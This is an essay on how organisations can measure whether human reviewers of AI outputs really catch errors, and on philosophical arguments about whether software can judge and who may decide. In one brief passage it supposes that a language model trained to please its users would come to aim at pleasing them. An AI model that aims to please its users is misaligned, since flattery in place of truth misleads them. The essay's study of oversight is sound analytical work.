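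If a manager plants 40 errors among a reviewer's cases and she catches 30, her catch rate is 75 per cent. With a different set of 40 she might have done better or worse, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 86 per cent. A colleague who caught 34 may be no better than she is. Catching 300 out of 400 would narrow the interval to about 71 to 79 per cent.

The airport data show how many planted errors a fair comparison between people requires. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the screeners' hit rates, meaning the share of the variation between them that comes from real differences in performance and not from chance. It increased with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

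new reliability = (k × r) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the original reliability and k is the number of images in the new test divided by the number in the original. On average, a screener had to see 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, took 214. By the same formula, a test with 40 images would have a reliability of only about 0.43, so more than half of the variation in scores would be due to chance.

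The test also became less informative over the four years. By the last six months it took 324 images to reach 0.8, and more than four-fifths of the screeners had not seen that many. Hit rates had risen so high that the screeners differed little. They may have improved or come to recognise the images, and the data cannot separate the two.

The interval of 60 to 86 per cent allows only for chance, not for planted errors that are easier to catch than real ones or for kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. In the *EduPanel* experiment, experts caught 29 per cent of the planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points and 55 per cent when it was off by four, so the score depended largely on which errors the researchers chose to plant.

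### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so a test also needs to measure her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs she rejects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which combines the detection and false-alarm rates into a measure of skill and a measure of caution.

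The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her skill is measured by d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, she cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her caution is measured by her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before rejecting an output, counted from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to reject outputs, and a negative one means she rejects them readily.

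d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0.674 for a hit rate of 75 per cent and −1.282 for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The reviewer's d′ is therefore about 1.96 and her criterion about 0.30.

Suppose she attends a training day and her hit rate rises to 88 per cent. The table shows two possible reasons, with rounded figures.

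| | Before training | After, if only more suspicious | After, if more skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 10% | 22% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.46 |
| Criterion | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

After training, a reviewer may catch more errors because she has become more skilled or only because she has become more suspicious. A manager who counted only the planted errors she caught would credit the training with the same success in both cases. Among 2,000 outputs with 80 errors, the reviewer would catch about ten more errors either way. But if she had only become more suspicious, she would also reject about 230 more correct outputs. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

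Small tests give imprecise estimates of d′. With 40 wrong and 40 correct cases, the 95 per cent interval for a d′ of 1.96 runs from about 1.3 to 2.6. That range includes the value after successful training, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish the two. The formulas also assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true.

The experts in the *EduPanel* experiment had a hit rate of 44 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. Buser and colleagues could not calculate either figure for the airport. The system counted how often screeners rejected bags with no planted image, but many of these rejections were correct because the bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. The researchers suggest also showing screeners prepared pictures of bags known to be harmless.

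### Blind re-reading

In blind re-reading, a second person judges a sample of past cases without seeing the machine's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Unlike planting, this can find errors the system actually makes, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

The sample has to include outputs that the reviewers accepted. In the earlier example, auditors might re-read all 10 overrides and a random 500 of the 1,990 acceptances. If 8 of the overrides were right and 18 of the 500 acceptances were wrong, about 72 errors got through that month. The reviewers therefore caught 8 of roughly 80 errors, or about 10 per cent. Auditors who re-read only the overrides would have found that 8 of the 10 were right, but not that the reviewers had missed most of the errors.

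When errors are rare, finding them takes a lot of re-reading. At an error rate of 4 per cent, someone has to re-read about 1,000 outputs to find 40. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but auditors must weight the results, or the system will look worse than it is.

Second readers make mistakes too, as the annotators of the dictated medical notes did, so auditors should settle disagreements with other evidence where they can, such as a biopsy result or an employer's time cards.

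In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable margin of error. It also expects them to have a way to reopen decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable. Sampling can measure review but cannot replace it. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that, under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions, a person must be meaningfully involved in every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked.

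### Time per case

If a body-camera recording lasts twelve minutes and the officer approves the report 40 seconds after opening it, the officer has not replayed the recording. Time per case can prove that a check did not happen, if someone has measured how long a proper check takes. A long time is much weaker evidence that a check did happen, since the officer may have left the report open while doing something else.

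*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how error detection depends on effort, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked figures in AI-written drafts against company statements, and the researchers limited how many lines of a statement it could look up. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The paper puts the time for each lookup at three minutes. At that pace, a person who approved each draft after three minutes could have checked only one line. People may search differently from the model, but they also can't verify a figure without looking at its source.

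Extra effort helps only if it goes into the right checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Some of the code was correct, some failed its automatic checks, and some passed them despite containing a defect. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they typed and clicked, and their pulse. Participants readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed defects that the automatic checks had not caught, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

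Neither the number of clicks and messages nor people's stated confidence would have shown who caught the defects. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of "yes", "no" and requests to fix things. But someone reading carefully may hardly touch the keyboard.

### What happened after an override

At Kenwood High School, safety officials cancelled the false gun alert within two minutes, but armed police came anyway. An audit that only counted overrides would record this as a success. Auditors also need to check whether each override stopped the action and whether the reviewer was right.

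The second point can be hard to establish, because an override may prevent anyone from checking whether it was right. If the airport officer releases a bag that the software marked, nobody opens it, and a knife inside goes unrecorded. The airport could search a random sample of released bags by hand. A bank, by contrast, learns whether people repay the loans that its staff approved against the software's advice, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid.

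Reviewers also need to know what their interventions achieve. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. For the first two months, the tutors' feedback did not change the assistant because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback first. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one said they "don't know whether it helps".

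In the ninth week, the researchers redesigned the tutors' screen and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. The new screen let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and write to students. It also showed them comments on their own feedback. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen can make up for a missing link between an intervention and its effect.

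The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, so it cannot show whether the redesign helped them catch more mistakes. The filter could also complicate an audit, because when reviewers choose their own cases, the errors they find are not a fair sample of the errors the system makes.

### How testing changes the work

Planted errors take up reviewers' time, and outside an airport they can be dangerous. A gun image planted in an airport scan disappears after the screener responds, but a false diagnosis planted in a patient's file could lead to treatment if nobody removed it. A hospital could use copies of old cases instead, though doctors who realise that no patient is waiting may read them differently.

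Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that nothing was planted in it. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

The ICO suggests a different test, called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether she defends a sound judgement or gives it up under pressure. But if she discovers the deception, she may start to distrust genuine information.

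Rewards and penalties can distort the results further. Some airports pay or penalise screeners according to their hit rate on planted images, and EU rules require those below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Because the hit rate ignores false alarms, a worried screener can raise it by stopping more bags. Productivity targets have the opposite effect because, as Gaube and colleagues note, they can reward people for accepting the AI's output quickly. Using the scores to decide what training a whole team needs would put less pressure on each screener and require fewer planted images per screener for a usable result.

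## Arguments from what judging is

Planted errors and blind re-reading can show how many mistakes a human reviewer catches. Software could take the same tests, and if it caught more mistakes than she did, her score would give no reason to keep her. Some philosophers would keep her anyway, because they hold that software does not judge at all, however accurate it is. They disagree about what software lacks, but that lack supports human review only if the task calls for judgement as well as a correct answer, and the reviewer actually exercises judgement.

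### The parrot that says "red"

In a 1956 essay, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what distinguishes a person who sees that something is red from a thing that merely reacts to red. As Brandom explains in *The Centrality of Sellars’s Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Sellars thought that observing takes two abilities. One is responding reliably to differences in the surroundings, which a thermostat does, and so does a lump of iron that rusts only in certain conditions. The other is taking part in the "game of giving and asking for reasons". A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things may respond as reliably as a person. But it does not treat red as implying coloured, as following from scarlet or as ruling out green. The argument runs:

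1. Judging that something is so means committing oneself to a claim that can support other claims and may itself need support.
2. Nobody can do this without knowing, at least in practice, what follows from the claim and what would count against it.
3. A system that only responds reliably does not know this.
4. Its response is therefore not a judgement.

This works against the face recognition software at the police van. A record showing that the wanted man has been in a prison cell since Tuesday counts against the match, because he can't also be standing in front of the officer. The software compares two templates and would return the same 0.64 whatever the record showed. An engineer could add a step that cancels alerts for people in custody, but that would give the system one such connection, while the officer can draw on connections nobody had thought of before that afternoon.

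Judging also includes withholding judgement. Sellars imagined John, who works in a tie shop and can reliably tell green ties from blue until someone installs electric lights. Under the new lights he calls blue ties green, and he discovers the mistake when he looks at them outside. He learns to say "It looks green", which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without claiming that it is. Designers can make a classifier give no answer below a certain score, but John holds back because he knows that electric light can make blue ties look green and that he could settle the question in daylight.

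A system that gives reasons is a harder case. Suppose a model that accepts images and text answers that the officer's two photographs show different men, because only one has a torn earlobe, then withdraws the answer when she points out that the custody photograph is older than the injury. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that text-only models may fit only an extreme version of Brandom's theory of meaning, in which connections between sentences are enough. Models that also take images could fit the version he holds, which includes connections to what a speaker perceives. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a model answering that Paris is the capital of France. The answer supports the conclusion that Paris is in France and conflicts with the claim that Lyon is the capital, and the model adjusts when someone corrects it. Leighton concludes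 that such models already take part in reasoning and are sensitive to its norms, but do not own their claims as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply the parrot example to AI and deny that tracing such connections is enough. They argue that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured, but cannot stop when a light turns red or be held responsible if it fails to. Whether it can stop depends on what engineers have connected it to, and driverless cars stop at red lights every day. The objection about responsibility remains, and Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes responsibility part of the criterion. For Fenoglio, undertaking a commitment means having a standing among others who can challenge and sanction you, and no evidence about a system's behaviour could show that it has this standing. Fenoglio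 leaves open whether future institutions could give it to an AI system.

The parrot failed because it lacked an ability, which anyone could have discovered by questioning it. On Fenoglio's account, a system that answers the questions well still fails, because of its place among people. That may be a good reason to keep people in charge, but it concerns who can answer for a decision, so the parrot example does little to support it.

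Even if only people can make claims, nobody has to check every output. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to instrument readings, which can justify a belief once a suitably placed person vouches for the instrument. They allow that a record of reliability may be enough, without a full explanation of how the machine works. They also want the people who rely on a system to be able to assess its use, which in policing includes whom it leads officers to arrest. A police scientist could therefore vouch for the face recognition software as a whole. Having the officer compare each pair of pictures would then need some other justification, such as the false alarms she catches.

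### Reckoning without caring

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a different line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Judgement, in a definition that Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Reckoning is the processing of representations by a system that does not understand what they are about. The term does not imply weak performance. Mitchell, a computer scientist and a friend of Smith's, counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and the prediction of protein structures as reckoning. Smith's argument amounts to this:

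1. To judge is to hold one's picture of the world answerable to the world, so that the world prevails when the two conflict.
2. Only a being to which it matters whether the picture is right can do this.
3. Nothing matters to existing AI systems.
4. They therefore reckon and do not judge.

*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish a particular object from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive". Face recognition software has the same limitation. It looks for any face that fits a template, while an officer using it is looking for one particular man and knows that his brother would be the wrong man, even with a perfect match score.

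The example proves less than Smith needs. A computer can read a stick's serial number, and if the trickster has copied the number too, the computer is no worse off than an officer faced with an identical twin. Smith could answer that an officer told about the twin would understand that she had been after someone else all along. But a language model told about the twin could also draw that conclusion, so the example supports his argument only if we assume that nothing matters to the model. Keer had trouble telling which parts of Smith's account describe a specific mechanism and which leave room for a future theory.

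*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) offers an account of how a language model could come to aim at truth. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because evolution preserved hearts that did so. Training likewise preserves the model settings that score well and weakens those that score badly. Much of the text a model learns from was written by people trying to say true things, and Cappelen and Dever argue that these people's intentions help to make truth the model's aim. By the same reasoning, a model trained to please its users would aim to please them, so a model's aim has to be checked. The account also does not show that a model cares about anything, since a heart has an aim in this sense and nothing matters to it. Mitchell still finds Smith's verdict correct because, in her view, chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

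The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a more practical objection. Smith's standard is an ideal, and if people often fall short of it, as he admits, their capacity for judgement is a weak reason for always keeping a person in the loop. An organisation would also need to know how often its staff judge well, and whether the results are worse when they fail or when software decides. Smith fears that people will use reckoning systems where judgement is needed, but he gives no way to identify those situations. Pamuk adds that many jobs consist largely of reckoning, and that a utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, would reject the division between reckoning and judgement.

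She finds a possible criterion in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh: political decisions need judgement and purely technical ones do not. Coeckelbergh thinks nearly every issue about AI is political, so by this criterion almost everything could need judgement. The criterion is more useful when applied to the parts of a task. Deciding how many false recalls a breast screening service should accept to find one more cancer is a choice between harms, whereas a biopsy can often settle whether a spot on a mammogram is a tumour. If the task is divided this way, Smith's argument gives a better reason for people to set the threshold than for people to read every scan.

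Smith also feared that admiration for reckoning would lead us to expect less of human thought, and nominal review is a good example. An airport officer who presses "search" 60 times without thinking is neither exercising judgement nor reckoning well.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, asks how far someone can stray from the right course before deserving blame. He answers that reasoning cannot fix the point in advance, because it depends on the particulars, and "the decision rests with perception". This perception includes more than eyesight. When two people raise their voices equally loudly, someone who knows the situation may see that only one of them has gone too far.

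Kant makes a related argument in *Critique of Pure Reason*, that applying a rule to a case must take something other than another rule. A doctor who knows the rule for treating a disease still has to recognise that this patient has it. If recognising that took a second rule, applying the second would take a third, and so on, and the doctor could never begin. Kant calls the ability to connect rules to cases a talent or natural gift, as Dubouclez (2022) notes. He holds that people can practise it but not learn it from instruction, and writes that "we know no remedy" for those who lack it.

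Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) turned this tradition against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. Simplified, their first argument is:

1. No list of rules captures moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. A machine therefore cannot replicate moral judgement.

The claim that machines only follow rules is true in the sense that they perform exact arithmetic. But nobody wrote rules for recognising a tumour into the software that reads mammograms. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the software's answers fitted labelled examples. Those who say that morality resists codification are talking about principles in terms such as "surrender" or "excessive force", which someone could write down and apply, rather than rules for combining numbers. Even if no such principles settle every case, a system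 that learned from cases might still answer correctly, as people do although their brain cells obey physical laws.

Kant's regress does not exclude such a system either. It shows that judgement cannot consist only of consulting rules, but a trained network does not consult a rule when it classifies an image as showing a tumour. Purves and colleagues recognised that rules were not the only issue. They listed abilities that moral judgement may require, including perceiving facts as morally relevant, moral imagination and experiences with a particular feel, and held that robots could not have them even in principle. That claim needs its own defence, because the uncodifiability of moral judgement does not establish that machines lack these abilities.

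The remaining worry is about unfamiliar cases. Kant thought examples could sharpen judgement, and that people with little natural judgement could never do without them. He called examples the "go-cart" of judgement, after the wheeled frame that kept toddlers upright. Trained software depends on its examples in a similar way. The software that told wolves from huskies by the snow had learned the wrong lesson from its examples. Mitchell uses a children's story in which a museum has a room for every category of thing, and a door marked "Everything Else" opens onto the outside world. She thinks AI still cannot deal reliably with whatever falls outside the familiar categories.

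Only testing can show how much worse than people an AI system is at handling the unexpected, and people are not always good at it either. In one study, most of the radiologists who searched a scan for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla inserted in it. Reviewers also need access to the particulars they are supposed to judge. Aristotle's judge can see the situation, but an officer with two stills, or a doctor reading a transcript of a conversation she barely remembers, has only the particulars that someone else's equipment kept. If particulars are the reason for having a person decide, the officer needs to see the man in person, and the doctor needs the recording or the patient.

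Purves and colleagues' second argument does not depend on machines making mistakes. They imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members. Even if he attacks only legitimate targets, something is wrong with his killing them for that reason. A machine has no bad motive, but it does not act for good reasons either, so its decisions are deficient in at least one respect. They do not say that this outweighs everything else, so someone who expects an autonomous weapon to spare many civilians could accept the argument and still prefer the weapon. Human operators can also fail to act for the right reasons, for example by approving a target to meet a quota.

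### Seven differences between people and language models

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that language models have only a substitute for each. They conclude that a model's output resembles a judgement without being one. The table separates their claims about how well models perform from their claims about what judging is.

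| Stage | Claim about performance | Claim about what judging is |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Models miss sarcasm and threats that people notice at once | Judgement starts from bodily and social experience |
| Parsing | Splitting words into fragments leads models to misread some negations | A judge takes in a situation and not a string of symbols |
| Experience | Models fail at intuitive physics and at tracking what others believe | Concepts come from a lived past |
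| Motivation | Training can leave models with inconsistent moral answers | A judge has emotions and goals of its own |
| Causality | Models do badly on unfamiliar questions about cause and effect | A judge reasons from causes and not from correlations |
| Metacognition | Models cannot tell when they are likely to be wrong, or decline to answer | An expression of doubt has to come from real doubt |
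| Value | No separate claim | Mistakes have consequences for the judge |

Anyone with access to a current model can test the claims in the middle column, and the strongest of them are false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that people can refrain from judging, while models must always predict. A model must produce a next word, but it can produce "I don't know". They reply that such phrases are only language and do not reflect any internal measure of confidence. This can be tested by checking whether a model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Fenoglio, who also denies that models make judgements, reviews studies in which models showed some ability to estimate what they know and to predict their own behaviour. In one, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and checked whether the model's reports about itself changed. The model had some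 awareness of its internal states, but this awareness was limited and very unreliable. The paper is therefore wrong to say that models lack metacognition entirely, but a hospital should not depend on a model to notice its own mistakes.

Other performance claims depend on which model is tested and when. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got very different results on Shin's written cases, and one model's failure is weak evidence about what all models must lack.

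A system's failures would not show that it does not judge. Cappelen and Dever call this inference the performance–existence fallacy. Children invent answers and abandon conversations, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also criticise the step from "it predicts the next word" to "it is just predicting the next word". A system that predicts the next word may also do other things, just as a van Gogh is both plant pigment suspended in oil and a work of art.

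When a claim about performance fails, Quattrociocchi and colleagues sometimes turn to a claim about what judging is. They say that models begin from text alone, then acknowledge that some take images and sound, but call this access "derivative" because the model does not explore the world with a body. A radiologist reading a scan does not explore the patient with her body either. She has other experience of bodies, but the paper would have to show that this experience is what makes her reading a judgement.

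Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry mainly about "Epistemia", their word for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and they say it persists even when a system is accurate and well calibrated. They also recommend testing whether models express doubt appropriately, decline when they should, and keep track of causes when familiar correlations break down. Those tests would be useful to a buyer, but a model that passed them all would still not count as judging under the paper's standard, so the results could not decide the dispute.

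Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them, and infer that it has whatever understanding requires. This does not settle the question either, because someone who doubts that ChatGPT understands anything will not accept that observation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would explain why better models have not ended them.

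One of the paper's points holds whichever side is right. A search engine returns several documents that the user has to compare, while a chatbot returns one finished answer, which the user can get without weighing any evidence. This would be true even if the chatbot judged perfectly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend human review with clear accountability for high-stakes uses. But the reviewer also receives a finished answer, so review helps only if her work makes her examine the evidence for it.

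### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person: an expert weighing it in their head, and a formula or table combining it by a fixed procedure, such as adding up weighted scores. He found about 20 studies comparing them on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the expert or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate. Formulas were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent.

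A formula that adds up scores lacks everything the four arguments call for. It cannot work out what follows from its prediction, nothing matters to it, it applies one written rule to every case, and it has no body, past or doubts. Yet it predicted better. This shows that a prediction can be more accurate without judgement, not that the formula judges. A premise about what judging is therefore cannot by itself support a conclusion about who will make fewer mistakes.

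Meehl compared ways of combining information, and people often supplied that information. For example, a formula can include a nurse's rating of how agitated a patient seems. His evidence therefore leaves room for human perception but casts doubt on how people usually weigh what they perceive.

Meehl also described the case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. Broken legs are too rare for it to have included them, yet anyone can see what one means for a trip to the cinema. This is the argument from particulars in miniature, and a little arithmetic shows how strong the particular has to be:

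odds that the formula is wrong = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (how common the new fact is when the formula is wrong ÷ how common it is when the formula is right)

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the formula makes sense only when these odds exceed one. The new fact must therefore be more than nine times as common among the formula's failures as among its successes. A broken leg easily meets this condition. The fact that the professor looked tired at lunch almost certainly does not, though it may feel just as relevant to someone who saw him.

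People tend to see too many reasons to overrule a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make more wrong exceptions than right ones. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled jobs. Managers who more often overruled the ranking hired workers who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their exceptions no better than chance.

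The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, as the child-welfare hotline staff may have done, and to have reacted less to striking events. Recognising a real exception therefore seems to be a skill that some people have in some jobs. An organisation can audit overrides to find out who has it, and could allow overrides only on the basis of the kinds of facts that have proved decisive before.

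All this evidence comes from questions whose answers could later be checked, such as whether a prisoner broke parole or a new employee stayed. No later event shows in the same way whether an air strike's expected military gain justified the expected civilian deaths, because people who agree on every fact about the strike can still disagree about that. Meehl's comparison cannot be made on such a question, because neither a formula nor a commander has a record of success to compare.

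## Arguments from who may judge

Some critics would want a person to decide even if software had a better record of success on such questions than any commander. They grant that a machine may reach the right answer, but hold that a decision to jail, treat or kill someone must also come from the right kind of decision-maker. Their reasons differ, and so do the resulting requirements for a human reviewer.

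### Weizenbaum's "ought"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that users believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that the limits on what computers should do are ethical rather than technical. In the central passage, quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of which may be correct, but says they would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

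Weizenbaum defended his book in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person who grows up among other people. McCarthy, an AI pioneer who had reviewed the book, could not see what was wrong with computer psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

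Weizenbaum is right that a correct answer can have an unacceptable basis. A program might be very good at predicting which defendants will flee before trial, partly because it uses their neighbours' arrest records. A court could reasonably refuse to jail a man for what his neighbours did, however accurate the program was. But a human judge who relied on the neighbours' records would be just as wrong, and a program limited to the man's own record would not have this fault. The example therefore shows that some reasons are unacceptable whether a person or a program uses them.

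Weizenbaum can rule out computers altogether only by also claiming that no basis for a decision is acceptable unless the decision-maker has lived a human life. He did not always go that far. He also wrote that we should not "now" give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because we do not yet know how to make them wise, which allows for a different answer later. His fear about patients is a prediction that researchers could test by comparing how people see themselves after treatment by a machine and after treatment by a therapist.

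### Someone who can answer for the decision

If a judge refuses bail, the defendant's lawyer can ask for reasons, a higher court can reverse the decision, and the public can blame the judge. Jing (2026) writes in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* that a machine-written text that people accept as a judgement may lack stated reasons, a way for a counterexample to change the conclusion, a way to withdraw it, and a person or "explicit structure" that bears the consequences. Jing is writing about scholarship in the humanities, but a defendant could make the same complaints about an automated bail decision.

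A language model can meet some of these complaints by giving reasons and accepting corrections, but it cannot bear the consequences. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former United Nations (UN) expert on unlawful killings, calls jailing or fining a robot an exercise in futility.

If a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, its makers cannot foresee everything it will do, and its operators cannot fully control it. It therefore seems unfair to blame either for the machine's mistakes, and pointless to blame the machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Robert Sparrow, later a co-author of *The Testimony Gap*, applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmers,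 the commander nor the machine itself could suitably be held responsible. He thought a war could be just only if someone could be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Heyns discussed similar issues in a 2013 report to the United Nations. Commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it was planned and failed to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. A commander who does not understand a weapon's programming may not meet this test for responsibility. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would usually have to do so in a foreign country and often could not afford it.

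The report also suggests ways for institutions to take responsibility for what machines do. States could name the responsible person before they use the weapon. They could record each operation and review the footage after every death, whoever died. They could divide responsibility among the people involved, or rely more on the state's own responsibility.

These measures would close much of the gap. A state can investigate, pay compensation and withdraw a weapon even if no individual foresaw the mistake. Others can blame a commander for taking the risk of releasing a weapon he knows is unpredictable, as they would blame a drunk driver. The remaining cases, in which everyone took reasonable care and the machine still killed the wrong person, are like the honest mistakes that careful soldiers make, for which nobody deserves blame either. Of the proposed measures, naming someone in advance looks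 safer than dividing responsibility afterwards because, as Heyns warns, sharing responsibility among everyone in effect leaves no one responsible.

Institutions are less able to answer for a particular case. A police force can explain why it bought face recognition software and report that about one alert in 32 is wrong. A man stopped in the street may accept all that and still ask, "Why me?" If the officer tells him that his ears match the photograph, he can reply that he has a brother. If the officer can say only that the software gave him a high score, he has nothing to dispute. A responsible institution can compensate him and improve its equipment, but someone who has examined his case is better able to give him a reason and to change her mind.

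### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the argument that people catch machines' errors to weaken as the machines improve. They instead defend keeping human judges on grounds of democratic equality, which do not depend on accuracy. In their view, people who judge others should themselves be liable to be affected by such judgements. A juror who votes to convict could one day be a defendant and, knowing this, decides with an attitude of "there but for the grace of God". A machine has no such stake, and they say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it also has robot defendants.

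*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) adds that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could shorten sentences for defendants who are old or ill. On the paper's view, that would presumably be a lenient rule rather than mercy, since mercy comes from someone who could have insisted on the full penalty and chose not to. A defendant might still prefer a lenient rule to the chance of a merciful judge.

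Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. If role reversal is meant to restrain people in power, for example, an elected legislature could cap the sentences an AI judge may impose, and its members would know that they might face that judge themselves. The cap would limit penalties in general, but no one who could be tried themselves would have considered the individual defendant's case.

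Human courts often achieve only a weak form of role reversal. A judge could face a charge of drink-driving, but a well-paid judge is unlikely to face eviction for unpaid rent. The argument also covers only some decisions. Nobody thinks a radiologist must be at risk of breast cancer to read a mammogram. The argument fits best where one citizen uses the power of the state against another, as in a trial or an arrest.

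Heyns raises a similar argument about war, that soldiers may put others at risk only while they are at risk themselves. An autonomous weapon has no life to risk, but someone who steers an armed drone from another continent is not at risk either. Heyns accepts that every unmanned weapon weakens this reciprocity, so the argument gives no clear reason to allow remote-controlled drones and forbid autonomous ones.

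### Dignity and the interest in fewer mistakes

Heyns asks separately whether autonomous weapons can choose targets as well as people do and whether they should, even if they can. On the first question, he concedes much to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that such weapons could save civilians. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns calls people's compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low". But he firmly opposes letting autonomous weapons choose targets, even if they can do it as well as people.

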